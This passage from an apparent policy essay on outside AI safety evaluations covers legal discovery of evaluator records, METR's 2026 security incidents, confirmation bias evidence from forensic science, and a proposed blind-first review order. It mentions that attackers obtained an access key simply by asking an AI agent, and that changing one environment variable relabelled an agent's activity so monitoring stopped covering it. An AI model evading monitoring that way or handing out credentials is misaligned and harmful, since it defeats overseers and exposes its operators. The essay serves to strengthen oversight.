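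The US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia rejected that argument in June 2020. Mandiant already had a contract to provide the same services after any breach, and the bank hadn't shown that the report would have been substantially different without the prospect of a lawsuit. Capital One had also used the report for more than its legal defence. Its board, regulators, outside auditor and dozens of employees had received copies.

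An ordinary AI safety review would probably have less protection, because evaluators would do it whether or not anyone expected a lawsuit. But the court ordered Capital One to produce the report under a protective order, which restricts how the other side may use it, so the order didn't make the report public. Charnock and colleagues want contracts to require evaluators to tell the developer about any legal demand for disclosure, where the law allows, and to seek the same kind of protection.

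Evaluators could also delete records on a fixed schedule, so there is less for a court to demand. But they generally can't destroy relevant evidence once they expect a lawsuit, and early deletion would leave them unable to defend a disputed finding. A court can still order people to testify about what they remember.

### METR's two security incidents

An evaluator's records can also be stolen. METR (2026) sorts the company data it holds into four categories. The first is published data, and the second is unpublished results and access keys for public models. The other two are more sensitive, and METR keeps them behind information barriers. The third includes results from private models, hidden chains of thought and the keys that give access to them. The fourth includes model architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents.

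Those barriers helped in March 2026, when the attackers stole METR's key to public models. The key belonged to a researcher who had no access to the two sensitive categories and was running AI agents on a personal cloud machine. A software fault had silently disabled the login. The attackers asked one of the agents for its key, then used about $600,000 worth of free credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice, partly because its evaluations routinely cause heavy use and odd errors.

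In May, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer gave outsiders a way into a database of unpublished results. The database should have contained nothing sensitive, but it included some data from the third category by mistake. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. METR found no sign that the attackers who probed the same endpoint that month had discovered it.

Both incidents were failures in handling records, and METR could have made them less dangerous by keeping fewer records. But evaluators who keep fewer records have to rely more on memory. Memories can't be copied from a server, but they are less accurate than records, and a developer can't inspect them.

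### Knowing what the developer thinks

A leak mainly harms the developer, but knowing the developer's conclusions can harm the evaluation. An evaluator who has read that the company considers a model safe may look less hard for faults or interpret a strange transcript too kindly. One who distrusts the company may do the opposite. Neither can judge the model again without that knowledge.

Forensic scientists have the same problem when they know what the police suspect. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, explains that people interpret evidence partly through their expectations, usually without noticing. Experience doesn't prevent this and can make it worse, because experts have stronger expectations. Trying hard to be impartial doesn't prevent it either, so Dror recommends changing the procedure.

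One such change is sequential unmasking, in which a fingerprint examiner writes down the features of the crime-scene print before seeing the suspect's print. An examiner who saw the suspect's clear print first might "find" its features in a smudged print from the crime scene. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* adds that the procedure limits what examiners may change after seeing the suspect's print and requires them to document any changes. An expanded version, described in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, orders all the relevant information, starting with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant.

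There is a lot of evidence that expectations influence forensic decisions. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found 29 studies of confirmation bias across 14 forensic disciplines. In one experiment, fingerprint examiners were likely to abandon a match they had previously declared after researchers linked the prints to a past misidentification. Participants in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* thought a face looked more like a criminal's when they were told that facial recognition software had scored it as similar, although the researchers had assigned the scores at random. A developer's automated safety scores might influence evaluators in the same way.

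The closest parallel to an outside evaluation is a second examiner checking a colleague's comparison of bullets. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, found only one empirical study of such checks. In that study, the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner didn't know the first one's conclusion. For example, if 2% of examiners who knew the conclusion disagreed with it, about 9% of those who didn't know it would disagree. The effect was stronger when the first examiner had higher professional status, which should worry a small evaluation group checking a famous AI company's work.

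This is good evidence that knowing a conclusion discourages examiners from disagreeing with it. It doesn't show that the blind examiners were right more often, because the study used real cases in which nobody knew the true answer. Some of the extra disagreement could have been mistakes.

### A blind-first order for AI reviews

An AI review could apply the same idea in six steps:

1. Before the model arrives, the evaluators write down their tests and which results would worry them.
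2. The company supplies what they need to run the model properly, such as its tools, its system prompt and the safeguards on each version, but none of its own conclusions.
3. The evaluators run their tests and record a verdict, with their level of confidence. Someone outside the team keeps a dated copy.
4. The company provides raw transcripts and logs without its scores.
5. The evaluators read the company's scores, then its explanations, and finally its overall assessment of the risk.
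6. They document every change to their verdict and the reason for it.

The fourth step would have been useful with Larch 5, whose testers scored two nearly complete protocols as failures because of a small error. Evaluators who read the transcripts before seeing the scores would have had to decide for themselves whether the error mattered.

Evaluators should stay free to change their verdict at the end. Forensic examiners face limits on revising their findings because a suspect's print shouldn't change what they saw in the print from the crime scene. But a company's results may reveal a mistake in the evaluators' tests, and a strict limit would stop the evaluators from correcting it.

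Each person can do this only once for a given question. After the fifth step, the same evaluators can't run a fully blind test of the next version unless it is so different that the old conclusions no longer matter. Embedded evaluators who attend company meetings may never be blind. Their organisation could have other colleagues run the blind tests, using only the material from the second step. These colleagues wouldn't need training records or internal reports, so few additional people would learn the company's most sensitive secrets.

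A blind phase takes time, so evaluators with only eight days might limit it to two days of automated tests. After an incident, they should probably skip it if waiting for the company's analysis would delay containing the harm.

### What familiarity is worth

Erasing everything evaluators know would also make them worse at their jobs. The weakness at Anthropic that METR called "highly non-obvious" is an example. Charnock and colleagues explain that changing one environment variable, a setting that programs read when they start, relabelled an agent's activity so that the monitoring no longer covered it. A reviewer that forgets each job, such as an AI model reset after every review, would have to find the weakness again.

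Experienced evaluators are also harder to mislead. Someone who read last year's incident log will notice if a whole type of incident is missing from this year's, while a newcomer may assume that no incidents of that type occurred.

Familiarity also saves time. If evaluators need four weeks to learn a company's systems, a team that changes every quarter spends about 31% of its time learning them, and one that changes every year spends about 8%. Evaluators who already know the systems can also start work sooner after an incident. Charnock and colleagues count this among the main benefits of embedding evaluators.

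The knowledge that makes evaluators better is mostly different from the knowledge a competitor would want. METR's most sensitive category contains both training processes and internal incidents, which makes sense for security because a leak of either could do serious harm. But evaluators usually need to remember only the incidents when they move from one review to the next. A developer could reasonably show its incident records to the whole standing team and the details of its training process to only one or two people.

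### Which kinds of staging still work

Staging access by a model's risk protects secrets from new evaluators, but much less from a team that has already seen the deepest level. It would work better if companies staged access by person as well as by model. If only two of five evaluators read the AL3 material, the chance of a leak in the earlier example falls from 9.6% to 3.9%, and the other three can run tests that don't require it. The company and the evaluators would then need a shared list of who has seen what, since they could no longer infer this from the current model's access level.

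Delaying disclosure until a later phase also reduces the risk, because the secret will stay valuable for less time after it is shared. This is useful when information stays relevant to safety for longer than it stays valuable to competitors, as with the records of an old training run. It is a bad choice for the reinforcement learning tasks of a model still in training, because evaluators need to see them while the company can still change them. The company can instead show samples of those tasks to very few people, or use an enclave for questions with a clear numerical answer.

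A company can make trust a condition of the first sensitive disclosure, but trust gives it little control over the evaluator afterwards. If it loses confidence in the evaluator, it can refuse the next request, but the evaluator keeps everything it has already received. The company should therefore check security, conflicts of interest and limits on future jobs before it shares anything sensitive. Gradually increasing access after each successful review is less reliable, because an evaluator who has handled only ordinary test results has not yet had to protect a valuable training method.

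The blind-first order, in which evaluators form their own judgement before seeing the company's conclusions, holds up best after access ends because it doesn't depend on anyone forgetting what they learned. It protects the evaluators' judgement but does little to protect the company's secrets, so it gives the company no reason to stop before the last disclosure. The contract should set a date for the company to hand over its conclusions, leaving the evaluators enough time to question them.
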